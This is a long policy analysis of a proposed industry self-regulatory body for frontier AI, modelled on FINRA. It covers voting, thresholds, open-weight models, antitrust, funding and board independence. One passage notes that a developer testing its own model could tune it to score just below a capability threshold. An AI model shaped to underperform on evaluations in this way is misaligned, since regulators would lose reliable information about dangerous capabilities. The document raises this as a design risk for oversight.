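Each of SAFA's three founders would make up a third of its membership. If SAFA decided by majority, any two founders could impose a rule on the third, perhaps one that suited their own products. If it required unanimity, each founder could block any rule, and the standards would be only as strict as the least willing founder would accept. Thomas wants developers to elect the industry's board members jointly, so that no firm controls a seat, but an election with three voters would do little to reduce any one firm's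 influence.

FINRA lost 163 firms in 2025 and gained 98, and no single broker has the leverage over it that a founder would have over SAFA. If one of the three founders left, SAFA would lose access to some of the world's most capable models and probably a large share of its income. A founder could benefit from this leverage without leaving, because the other two would consider the risk of its departure whenever they drafted a rule it disliked.

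Confidentiality is also harder to protect in a small group. FINRA publishes its industry data only in aggregate, and a total for 3,184 firms reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Suppose SAFA published only the average number of security incidents per member, and the average was four. A founder that had two incidents would know that its two rivals had ten between them. If the press had reported that one rival had a single incident, the founder would know that the other had nine. An anonymous case study would be almost as easy to trace. Members might therefore report less to SAFA than they would to a body with more members, or insist that it publish very little.

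Thomas expects rivalry to help with enforcement. Developers face different compliance costs, so some company will always gain from making the others obey a particular standard. Three companies that hire one another's staff and study one another's models are also well placed to notice a breach. But a complaint is useful only if someone independent acts on it. A company may do better to keep quiet if the company it would accuse helps run the body and can complain in return.

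InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) reports that executives at small brokerages have complained privately for years that FINRA targets firms without the resources or clout to fight back. SAFA would begin with no such members, and every company it might want to discipline could afford a long dispute.

Three members could still be enough if they built nearly all the dangerous models. Before the SEC registers a securities association, it must find that the number and location of the members, and the scope of their business, allow the association to do its job. A similar test for AI would depend more on which companies were missing than on how many had joined, because a nonmember's model could help someone make a biological weapon and harm people with no connection to the developer. A dishonest broker outside FINRA mainly harms its own customers.

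### Where the frontier begins

Congress, not FINRA, defined brokers by their activity, which is trading securities for other people as a business. The SEC handles exemptions. In 2023, for example, it narrowed one that had let some firms trading with their own money stay outside FINRA. Frontier developers have no such distinct activity. They train models, as many smaller companies do, and the difference is one of degree, so somebody has to choose a threshold.

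| Design | First test | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Google (FARO) | 10^26 training operations, as a placeholder | NIST or FARO |
| Thomas | 10^26 training operations | The supervising agency, advised by the SRO |
| Hassabis | Scores on a set of benchmarks | The standards body |
| SAFA, as reported | Benchmarks not yet announced | SAFA |

The figure of 10^26 refers to the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A hundred thousand chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in about a month. A company can work out the total before it starts training, and outsiders can estimate it if they know how many chips the company used and for how long.

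The count measures the size of the effort but is a poor guide to what the model can do. Google concedes that it covers some models that pose little risk and misses others that pose more. In its paper, Google proposes promptly replacing the count with a capability standard, which would assess whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Thomas accepts the imprecision for now, partly because only a handful of models on the market exceed the threshold. But the small number of models above the threshold does not show that those below it are harmless.

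Hassabis would start with capability, measured by scores on benchmarks (standardised tests). Capability is closer to what a regulator cares about, but a developer would learn only after training a model whether the rules covered it. If the developer ran the tests itself, it could also make the model score just below the threshold.

If regular updates to the benchmarks raise the threshold as the best models improve, a model that counts as frontier one year may be exempt two years later, even though it is just as able to help someone make a pathogen. Google's standard would avoid this because it depends only on what a model can do.

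### Three hard cases

The first case is a very capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, such as training a small model on a larger one's answers or letting a model reason for longer before it replies, and neither method need add much to the training total. Google's placeholder and Thomas's initial threshold would both miss such a model, however good it was at hacking. Thomas would let the supervising agency designate individual developers, but mainly to catch companies organised to evade the rules. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover the model if it scored well enough.

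This case is a reason to prefer capability tests, and it will become more common as training methods improve. The count of operations could still be useful as a screen. A regulator could set a much lower threshold, require developers to test every model above it, and use the results to decide which models the full rules covered. Developers would then have some warning, but they would have to test many models that turned out to be harmless.

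A Chinese open-weight model running on American servers is harder to deal with. Its developer has published the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Hassabis writes that his framework could apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed. But during the voluntary phase, a laboratory in China could post its model online without submitting it for testing. Compulsory tests would have more effect, although Hassabis does not explain who would submit a model if its developer refused.

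Thomas puts the duty on the companies that run the model. The supervising agency could test open-weight models at public expense and would keep a registry of those that passed. American companies could deploy only registered models, and they would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not altered a model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. The law would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering closed foreign models until the SRO had certified the American version. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. Thomas argues that their staff could not get the security clearances that some tests require, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write rules for the American market.

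This would work fairly well for businesses, which account for most of the use, but it would not stop a determined person from downloading a model and running it at home. In the long run, Thomas favours Google's idea of reciprocity, under which each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. That might suit close allies, but the United States is unlikely to accept a Chinese certificate for a model with advanced hacking skills.

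Finally, a developer might use a model only inside the company. Hassabis ties outside review to release, and Google's paper proposes that developers confirm before a release that they followed their safety procedures. A laboratory could run its most powerful model for months, perhaps to help design the next one, without triggering either check. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a model can do damage outside the company before anyone sells it. Thomas's rules explicitly cover models for internal use, which is the better approach, though it depends on developers disclosing models that outsiders may not know exist.

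### Who benefits from the threshold

Thomas gives the supervising agency control of the threshold because the threshold determines who pays to comply and who votes on the rules. Established companies could gain from a low threshold, which would impose testing costs on smaller challengers, or from a high one, which would exclude challengers while members wrote rules they would later have to follow. Members could also favour benchmarks on which their own models scored below the threshold. Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry "significant prestige", and if customers took it as a sign of quality, its holders would have another reason to keep the group small.

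SAFA would leave these choices to the companies with the most to gain from them. Hassabis's standards body would also set its own threshold, but with federal oversight and open-source representatives on its board. Google's paper does not specify whether NIST or FARO would write the permanent standard. This matters because NIST is a government agency, while FARO would have industry representatives on its board.

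Gondwe (2026) objects in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that by reserving a special regulator for frontier models, Google is helping to decide which harms deserve attention. Chatbots and automated hiring tools would stay under existing law, which he thinks handles poorly the harm that builds up through many small decisions. He is right that Google has an interest in where this boundary lies. But a regulator that also covered everyday uses of AI would need to oversee far more companies and acquire very different expertise, and might do its work on weapons and hacking less well.

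### Would the rules keep newcomers out?

李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA will become a barrier to entry, and that open-source developers in particular will have trouble helping to set the standards. FINRA's history gives the fear some support. It had 4,455 member firms at the end of 2011, about 1,300 more than it has now, and since 2021 small firms have accounted for the whole net decline. FINRA lists regulatory costs among the likely causes, along with competition, the advantages of scale in technology and succession planning. The membership figures cannot show how much each one contributed.

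The usual reply is that the rules would not apply to most newcomers. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. Thomas adds that taking part would cost very little compared with the computing needed to train a frontier model. These are good answers for a university laboratory or a startup that builds on another company's model. They are less reassuring for a company about to reach the frontier, because it would take on the costs just as it began to compete with the members, under rules it had not helped to write. Thomas therefore wants the criteria to include startups that develop new models, so that they have a say.

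For open-weight developers, the content of the rules may matter more than the cost. Hassabis expects laboratories to work with the standards body on critical vulnerabilities that appear after release. A company can repair or withdraw a closed model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would therefore ban open-weight frontier models.

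There may be a good safety argument for such a rule when a model is dangerous enough, but the rule would also remove competitors of SAFA's three founders, whose best models are closed. To adopt a rule with a comparable effect on brokers, FINRA would have to satisfy the SEC that the burden on competition was necessary, whereas SAFA would not have to satisfy anyone.

### Agreements between competitors

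The founders could still face an antitrust lawsuit afterwards. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

An agreement on how to test models would probably fall under the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that it ordinarily should, and cites the National Cooperative Research and Production Act as a precedent. Since 2004 that law has guaranteed that standards bodies are judged under the rule of reason, and if they notify the government of their work, it also limits the damages they face. But a body qualifies only if its procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal, and the protection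 does not extend to the companies taking part. SAFA might not qualify if its three founders wrote the standards alone.

Refusing to deal with an outsider is legally riskier. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, the case about the telephone lines, the Supreme Court reasoned that without the Exchange Act the members' joint refusal would plainly have been an illegal group boycott. The Act did not expressly exempt exchanges from antitrust law, and it could excuse a restraint only where self-regulation required one. The Court also stressed that the SEC had no power at the time to review such decisions, so nothing in the regulatory scheme guarded against abuse.

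In 1975 Congress gave the SEC that power. The same year, in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, the Supreme Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had authority over them and actively used it. An SRO's protection from antitrust law therefore depends heavily on its supervisor, and SAFA would have no supervisor.

Google also rents out computing power, so the founders might consider agreeing not to host any model that failed SAFA's tests. A developer they shut out could sue for triple damages, as Silver did, and argue that the agreement was a boycott. Thomas's plan would produce much the same result lawfully, because Congress would impose the restriction on every cloud company.

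A joint slowdown would carry even more antitrust risk, because the companies would be agreeing to limit what they sell. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised. A safety motive might not make the pause lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI companies could try to distinguish their case, but their argument would be similar.

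A company can slow down on its own without breaking Section 1. According to Stan, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would do so. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, so developers want an agreement. Hassabis's standards body could coordinate a slowdown, and federal oversight would strengthen its legal position. The safest course, though, would be for Congress to write an exemption or let an agency order the slowdown.

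The legal uncertainty may already be limiting safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Lawfare suggested that fear of regulatory scrutiny might explain why they excluded unreleased models. SAFA's work would involve unreleased models, whose abilities and launch dates are commercial secrets. Independent testers could reduce the risk by keeping each company's results from the other two.

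The government has sent mixed signals. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to create clear safe harbours for work on AI safety. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but warned companies about "information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Even generous guidance would not bind the courts or stop a rival from suing.

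A statute could settle the matter, and Thomas wants one that includes an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until Congress passes one, SAFA could lower its antitrust risk by opening membership to any developer, publishing its reasons and hearing a company before ruling against it. It would also have to let each member decide for itself when to release a model and whether to do business with nonmembers.

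## Funding by members

FINRA receives no taxpayer money, and most of its income comes from the firms it regulates. Critics of an industry-funded AI regulator see this as a conflict of interest. But a brokerage firm cannot stop its payments over a FINRA investigation it dislikes, while SAFA's founders might be able to withdraw their funding for that reason.

### What brokers pay

Three fees supply most of FINRA's income. In a notice in the Federal Register (2024), FINRA linked each of them to something that makes a firm more expensive to supervise:

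- The Gross Income Assessment is an annual charge on a firm's revenue in the previous year.
- The Trading Activity Fee is a monthly charge on a firm's trades.
- The Personnel Assessment is an annual charge for registered representatives, with a lower rate per head for larger firms.

FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule* lists the rates for the Gross Income Assessment up to 2029. In 2025 a firm paid $1,200 on its first $1 million of revenue, 0.1732% on the next $24 million and 0.3705% on the next $25 million. A firm with $10 million in revenue owed $16,788. FINRA is raising the rates in stages, so by 2028 the firm will owe $21,720 on the same revenue.

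Firms also pay for particular services, such as qualifying exams and reviews of their advertisements, and stock exchanges pay FINRA to watch trading on their markets. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), its operating revenue in 2025 was $1,663 million. About 60% came from regulatory fees, 23% from charges for services and 17% from contracts. FINRA spent $1,716 million, two-thirds of it on staff. Spending exceeded operating revenue only because the board had approved $150 million in rebates to member firms, and investment returns of $222 million helped turn the shortfall into a surplus of $253 million. FINRA also has about $2.3 billion in reserves, which came mainly from the sale of its stake in the Nasdaq stock market. The board tries to keep at least a year's spending in reserve.

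FINRA's board approves every change in fees, and FINRA then files the change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Fees do not need the SEC's advance approval. In 2026, for example, FINRA set charges to pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in American stocks and options, and they took effect as soon as the SEC received the filing.

A firm that objects to a fee has to persuade the SEC or a court. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that put two-thirds of the database's cost on the industry and one-third on FINRA and the exchanges. A federal appeals court threw out the plan in July 2025, and in March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that lasts only two years, according to FINRA's accounts.

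Fines need separate rules, because a regulator that depended on them for income would have a reason to go looking for violations. According to its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026), FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines, sets no target for them and ignores them when setting staff pay. The board or its finance committee must approve any use of the money, and can do so only for one-off projects that improve oversight or compliance, for education and training, for projects needed to meet a new legal or audit requirement, or for rebuilding the reserves if they fall too low.

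These categories are fairly broad. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, it imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025 and had $84.9 million of qualifying spending, including $8.8 million for training its own staff. It paid the remaining $10.7 million from reserves and surplus, so another $10 million in fines would have saved it $10 million of its other money. This leaves some temptation to impose more fines, but fines make up less than 5% of FINRA's income, and it has little need for more when it can return $150 million to its members.

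### Who pays and who can stop paying

The argument against industry money is that if a regulator relies on the firms it regulates to pay its staff, and those firms can reduce the funding, its managers have a reason not to offend them. The firms don't need to make a threat, because a manager deciding whether to open an awkward investigation just before members renew their dues will already see the risk.

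The argument conflates who supplies the money with whether the supplier can withhold it. The industry funds FINRA, but a firm that refused to pay would lose its membership and, with it, the right to deal in securities with the public. A firm can avoid the fees by leaving the brokerage business, and some do, but a firm that left to punish FINRA would give up its own brokerage income. Public funding can be less secure, because Congress can cut an agency's budget in any year, including one in which the agency has annoyed an industry with allies in Congress.

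FINRA's members still have some influence over its budget as a group, because industry governors sit on the board that approves it. FINRA planned to spend about 10% less on operations in 2026 than it had budgeted for 2025, even though its revenue was rising. Its staff fell from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025. FINRA attributes the cuts to a reorganisation that made it more efficient, and it counts it as an achievement that its fees are near their lowest share of members' revenue in at least 15 years. That explanation may be right, but firms that wanted a weaker regulator would also welcome a cheaper one, and they can ask for one even though their fees are compulsory.

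Compulsory fees also give FINRA an interest in the industry's growth, because it earns more when firms trade more and when their revenues rise. The fees sensibly rise with FINRA's workload, but a regulator paid this way may be slow to discourage a profitable boom. The rebates reduce the problem because FINRA returns some of what it collects in a good year.

### The credit-rating agencies

In a Council on Foreign Relations article on the design of an AI regulator, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call credit rating the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscription. The agencies then began to charge the companies and banks that issue the bonds. By the 2000s, banks were paying Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch to rate securities built from bundles of home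 loans. The official inquiry into the 2008 crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 later lost it.

This seems to refute the defence of FINRA, because issuers as a group had almost as little choice about paying for ratings as brokers have about paying FINRA. Many banks and funds could hold only securities with good ratings, so an issuer that refused to buy a rating would have struggled to sell its bonds.

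But an issuer could show a planned security to two or three rating agencies, learn roughly what rating each would give, and hire the most generous. An agency that lost the contract earned little or nothing for its work. Much of the business also came from a few customers. When SEC staff examined the agencies in 2008, they found that 12 banks had arranged about 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in their sample. An agency that disappointed one of those banks risked losing many future contracts.

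A broker cannot shop around in this way because FINRA has no competitor for the supervision of ordinary brokers. FINRA's fees also depend on a firm's revenue, trading and staff, regardless of what its examiners find. The defence therefore holds in a narrower form, in which compulsory payment protects a regulator if the payer also cannot choose who receives the money or make the payment depend on the regulator's findings.

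The rating agencies' fees were only one cause of their mistakes. Their models relied on data from decades without a nationwide fall in house prices, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same error. But an agency that found the error first and lowered its ratings would have lost business to the others.

The comparison matters because one of SAFA's planned functions is to set the qualifications for independent auditors. If each developer chose an auditor from the approved list and paid for the audit, the auditors would be in the same position as the rating agencies, even if SAFA's own income were secure. An auditor known for passing models quickly would attract clients.

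SAFA could avoid this by assigning an auditor to each developer and paying all the auditors from a common fund. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a similar system for rating complex securities. The final law left the decision to the SEC after a study, and the SEC never adopted the system.

### What SAFA might cost

Nothing is publicly known about how SAFA would be funded. Neither Stan nor 李, who gives a much fuller account of the plan, mentions a budget, a membership fee or a funder. The three founders would presumably pay at first, since no other company has joined.

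Some frontier AI developers have paid for safety work together before, on a small scale. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which an outside organisation administers, supports independent research. It has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. Thomas uses a benchmark of about $1 million a year for an AI engineer. At that rate, $10 million would pay about ten engineers for a year.

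An example with a larger budget shows how much SAFA's funding would depend on each founder. The figures are illustrative, and the members' revenues are invented. In this example, SAFA employs 100 engineers at $1 million each and spends $50 million on computing, for a total of $150 million a year, less than a tenth of what FINRA spends. Its three members, A, B and C, have annual revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion.

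If they split the budget equally, each would pay $50 million. If they split it in proportion to revenue, A would pay $90 million, B $45 million and C $15 million. The table shows what would happen if one of them left and SAFA kept spending $50 million on computing.

| Who leaves | Income left | Engineers SAFA could still pay | Rise in the others' bills to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member, equal split | $100 million | 50 | 50% |
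| A, split by revenue | $60 million | 10 | 150% |
| B, split by revenue | $105 million | 55 | 43% |
| C, split by revenue | $135 million | 85 | 11% |

Charging members by revenue looks fairer than charging them equal shares, and it would leave SAFA in reasonable shape if member C left. But SAFA would lose nine-tenths of its engineers if A left. With equal shares, it would lose half of them if any of the three members left. By contrast, if FINRA's 3,184 firms all paid the same amount and one left, the others would have to pay only 0.03% more.

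A formula based on revenue would also start an argument about which revenue to count. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a charge on total revenue would cost it far more than a charge on revenue from AI.

The whole budget in the example is 0.15% of the three members' combined revenue, so B and C could easily afford to replace A's share. But they would be paying more for a SAFA that supervised only them, while A competed with them outside the rules, so they might prefer a smaller SAFA or none.

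If the founders paid an extra year's dues at the start, SAFA would have a reserve of $150 million. Under the split by revenue, A's departure would leave a gap of $90 million a year, which the reserve would cover for 20 months. The membership contract could also require a departing company to keep paying for two or three years. Either measure might give SAFA time to finish an investigation that a member wanted to stop. But the founders would have to agree to these measures in advance, and each founder would be giving up some of its leverage.

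Payment in kind would need similar protection. Google could supply SAFA's computing power from its own data centres, which would cut the cash budget by a third in the example. But SAFA would then depend on one member for the machines it uses to test the other two members' models.

### Other ways to pay

Hassabis wants his standards body to have substantial funding to attract excellent technical staff and test models on a large scale. He thinks most of the money would probably come from industry, but he does not specify how the companies would divide the cost or whether one could stop paying. In the voluntary phase, a developer could presumably withdraw its money along with its models. Once a model had to pass the tests before its developer could sell it in the United States, the law could also make payment a condition of sale. The body's income would then be about as secure as FINRA's, though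 it would still come from a handful of companies.

Thomas would charge the companies that provide computing power, to avoid relying on so few payers. These providers would pass the cost on to their customers, so everyone who ran AI on American infrastructure would contribute, including companies using foreign or open-weight models. No single developer would supply enough of the money to have much leverage. Congress would set a minimum and maximum levy as a percentage of spending on computing.

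At a rate of 0.1%, every $100 billion spent on computing would raise $100 million, enough for the 100 engineers in the example. The minimum rate is the most valuable part of the plan because, without it, the supervising agency could underfund an SRO it disliked by rejecting its budgets. The maximum rate should reassure the companies that the SRO cannot keep growing at their expense.

Unless Congress limited the levy to computing for AI, hospitals that rented servers to store their records would also have to pay it. If it applied only to sales of computing power, the largest developers could avoid it by training models in their own data centres. If Congress counted internal use as well, Google would pay as both a provider and a developer, and would probably be one of the largest contributors again. But Google could not withhold the money, which matters more than the size of its share.

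SAFA could not copy this plan, because only Congress can impose such a levy. If the leading cloud companies agreed to add a surcharge to their customers' bills, they could be accused of price-fixing.

A proposal by Council on Foreign Relations authors would divide the funding by function. Only non-industry money would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. The proposal suggests pairing a body such as RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with one such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

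This division makes sense because a company gains more from influencing how a safe model is defined than from influencing the software that runs a test. Writing standards also takes far less computing than testing models, so donors or the government could more easily afford it. SAFA's founders plan to start with standards. All four of SAFA's reported functions involve setting them, so if the founders paid for this work, industry money would fund what the division is most meant to keep it out of.

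However, neutral money may be hard to find. The authors do not name a source, and they want no money generated by an AI company to influence the standards. A strict reading of that condition would exclude some of the most likely donors. The philanthropic backers of the AI Safety Fund include Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Government money would meet the condition, but Congress could withdraw it.

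Under the proposal, the industry's share of the funding would come from agreements in which each developer commits to several years of payments and to giving evaluators access to its models, including unreleased ones. Combining the two commitments would prevent a developer from quietly ending its funding while appearing to cooperate, or from continuing to pay while denying evaluators access. This would be a clear improvement on annual dues. But unless a law required companies to renew the agreements when they expired, the evaluators would have a reason to be lenient in the final year.

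## Independence of the board and staff

Because fees are compulsory, a brokerage firm cannot starve FINRA of money, but companies have other ways to influence a regulator. They can help choose the people who run it, and they can offer its staff better-paid jobs. Independence therefore has three parts:

- Independence from members means that no regulated company, alone or with others, can appoint, dismiss or reward the people who make decisions about it.
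- Independence from the government of the day means that the politicians in office cannot dismiss those people over a decision they dislike.
- Independence in hiring means that the staff who write and apply the rules own no part of a regulated company, are not on loan from one and are not negotiating a job with one.

A body can have some of these protections and lack others. No AI company chooses CAISI's director, but the administration can replace the director. The president could not replace SAFA's board, but three AI companies would choose its first members.

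The definition covers what other people can do to a decision-maker, but not the decision-maker's own opinions. A retired broker with no remaining ties to the industry counts as independent, even if they side with brokers in most arguments.

### Who sits on FINRA's board

In July 2026 FINRA's board had 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, by Thomas's count. The chief executive also has a seat and belongs to neither group. Under FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, the board must have between 16 and 25 governors, and the public governors must outnumber the industry governors. The Exchange Act requires only that one or more directors represent investors and issuers of securities and have no association with a broker.

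The board's public majority dates from a scandal in the 1990s. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, and academics noticed that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at customers' expense. According to Stoltmann and Edwards's *FINRA Governance Review*, FINRA's predecessor had known the facts for some time and done nothing. It then agreed to give people from outside the industry a majority on its board.

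Under FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation*, member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from mid-size firms and three from large firms. Each firm votes only for the seats in its own size class. A candidate whom the nominating committee passed over can get on the ballot with signatures from 3% of the firms in the candidate's size class. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from the nominating committee's candidates. Public governors must make up at least half of that committee.

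Elected and appointed governors serve staggered three-year terms and can serve no more than two in a row. Removing a governor takes the votes of two-thirds of the board, or 16 votes at its July size, so neither the public governors nor the industry governors could remove the other group on their own.

A public governor cannot have worked for, run or controlled a brokerage firm, or worked for or advised an SRO, within the past year. Public governors must also have no "material business relationship" with a broker or an SRO, apart from serving as an SRO's public director. If a governor no longer qualifies for a seat, and staying on would upset the required balance, the other governors can end the governor's term by majority vote.

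These rules leave the public governors with a thin majority. When all 23 governors vote, 12 votes carry a motion, so the ten industry governors need the votes of two public governors, or of one public governor and the chief executive. A meeting can go ahead with only half the public governors present, so six of them could face all ten industry governors. But the industry governors do not always vote together, since small firms and large ones often want different rules.

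### Composition drift

The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns of "composition drift", in which a board's public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities move away from the public's. It describes this as a continuing concern at FINRA, even though public members hold a majority of the board.

FINRA's rules make it easy for its board to drift toward the industry. A person can spend 30 years at a Wall Street firm, leave, wait a year and qualify as a public governor. The board, including its industry governors, then votes on the appointment. Each new governor later helps choose others, so the board can drift without any single appointment looking outrageous.

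Stoltmann and Edwards give the example of William Heyman, who became FINRA's chairman in 2017. Heyman joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. The predecessor reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as a public governor in 2006, although he worked for the same insurance company throughout. While he was a public governor, he was also a director of a bank that owned a FINRA member firm. The SEC would not allow its own staff to do this, because they may not serve as directors of any company it regulates.

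Stoltmann and Edwards also accuse Heyman of exceeding the term limit, since he had served for about 14 years. That charge is less certain, because the by-laws started a new cycle of terms once the three-year transition after the 2007 merger ended, and they do not make clear whether earlier years count.

Their report named five of the 13 sitting public governors as examples, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors*. If all five had sided with the ten industry governors, the industry would have had 15 of the board's 24 votes. The report documents the governors' ties but doesn't show how they voted. Stoltmann was president of an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, and those lawyers would benefit from a stricter FINRA.

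Some critics worry instead that FINRA is too independent. Stoltmann and Edwards quote Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, as finding in FINRA "a troubling independence from government, industry, and the public". A board that nobody outside can dismiss is as well protected when it does its job badly as when it makes an unpopular decision.

### When staff change sides

Regulators also lose staff to the companies they regulate. An examiner who hopes to work for a firm may go easy on it, or may be especially tough because firms pay well for people who know how to find violations. Researchers have found evidence of both.

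Ed deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers for *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been more aggressive in their SEC cases, though the study found some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, found that credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated gave those companies more generous ratings shortly before they left. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found a similar pattern at the US patent office in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), where examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

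The difference may come from how visible the work is and whom it affects. Trial lawyers build their reputations by winning in public, usually against someone other than their next employer. Credit analysts and patent examiners make many small judgements, hard for outsiders to check, about companies that may hire them. AI evaluation looks more like the analyst's job, because evaluators would deal directly with the few laboratories that could offer them comparable posts. Still, those laboratories employ people to attack their own models, so an evaluator who finds a serious flaw also demonstrates a skill they hire for.

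None of these studies tests composition drift. There is much less evidence on boards, and it is hard to collect because FINRA's board has always had a public majority, so there is no period without one for comparison.

Officials already move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, resigned in September 2026 over a job at Anthropic. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards against the conflict of interest had lasted five days. A year earlier, the British committee ACOBA had reviewed former prime minister Rishi Sunak's paid post as a senior adviser to the same company (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, 2025).

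The usual remedy is a waiting period before a regulator's employee can join a regulated company. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year, a one-year wait could cost an AI engineer up to that amount, and many would refuse the job unless the regulator paid them to wait. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would combine conflict rules with stable careers and scholarships in return for service, to give evaluators less reason to leave. This seems more promising than a ban alone, although it would take years to produce experienced staff.

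### Senator Warren's complaint

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator and FINRA's best-known critic in Congress, has argued for years that it favours the brokers who fund it over their customers. In a letter to FINRA's chief executive, Warren (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that enforcement actions had fallen to 426 in 2023, the fewest since FINRA began and less than half the 2015 peak. The fall followed an internal reorganisation called FINRA360, and she wrote that it appeared to be part of a deliberate effort to deregulate.

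A FINRA spokesperson told Bloomberg that any suggestion of a weaker effort was "just dead wrong" and that there were fewer offenders because FINRA had removed so many. In InvestmentNews' *Elizabeth Warren presses for details on Finra's enforcement slowdown*, a spokesperson said FINRA had merged two enforcement divisions in its reorganisation to make investigations more efficient.

In her letter, Warren replied to the first defence that the SEC's own case numbers had stayed fairly steady over the same years, which would be odd if misconduct had collapsed. The comparison is imperfect because the SEC polices many companies besides brokers. FINRA's membership also shrank in that time, but by much less than half.

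Public governors held a majority of the board throughout the decline. The decline may have an innocent explanation, in which case it is not evidence of capture. But if Warren is right that it reflects capture, a public majority did not prevent that, and a new AI body that copied FINRA's board exactly could still be captured.

### Boards for an AI regulator

Hassabis wants independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board of his standards body. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, assumes that the AI companies would have seats too. The open-source seats would represent developers who often compete with the largest laboratories, but these developers are also part of the industry and have their own interests. If the board counted them as independent, industry could hold a majority without the official count showing it.

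Google's FARO would also have a mixed board that included industry representatives. "Mixed" could describe FINRA's board or one with nine company executives and one professor. A mixed board's independence depends on the ratio of industry to outside members and on who fills the outside seats.

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. He wants the independent governors to have judgement and political skill, and thinks an activist investor would be closer to the right profile than the eminent scientists Hassabis has in mind. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. A candidate would need separate majorities among the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervising agency could veto the choice.

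On a board with FINRA's numbers, a candidate would need six of the ten industry votes and seven of the 12 independent votes. The independent governors could therefore keep out an ally of industry, which FINRA's public governors can do only if they vote together. But five industry governors could also block any independent candidate, which FINRA's industry governors cannot do alone because its board votes as a single body.

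Thomas sees the double majority as the best way to find independent governors whom the industry respects, and companies may obey a regulator more readily if they helped choose its leaders. But a persistent critic of the laboratories would probably never get a seat. The rule could also produce deadlock, and each empty independent seat would weaken the independent majority. If the supervising agency could fill any seat that stayed vacant for, say, 90 days, both groups would have a reason to compromise.

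When FINRA was being formed in 2007, the Massachusetts securities regulator proposed a different method, in which investors' representatives would choose the public governors, with groups such as the Consumer Federation of America taking part. FINRA did not adopt the idea. A related proposal for AI, from the Council on Foreign Relations, would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations. People chosen this way would not owe their seats to the laboratories, but each would answer to an outside group with its own agenda, and some might know little about AI.

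Thomas is less strict about staff. Full-time employees would report to the board, but the committees that draft technical rules would include people on loan from member companies. He expects the permanent staff to become loyal to the SRO and the borrowed experts to keep it up to date. But an engineer returning to Google in six months has an obvious reason to avoid a rule that Google dislikes. The SRO could reduce this risk by having borrowed staff explain how models work while permanent staff set the pass mark.

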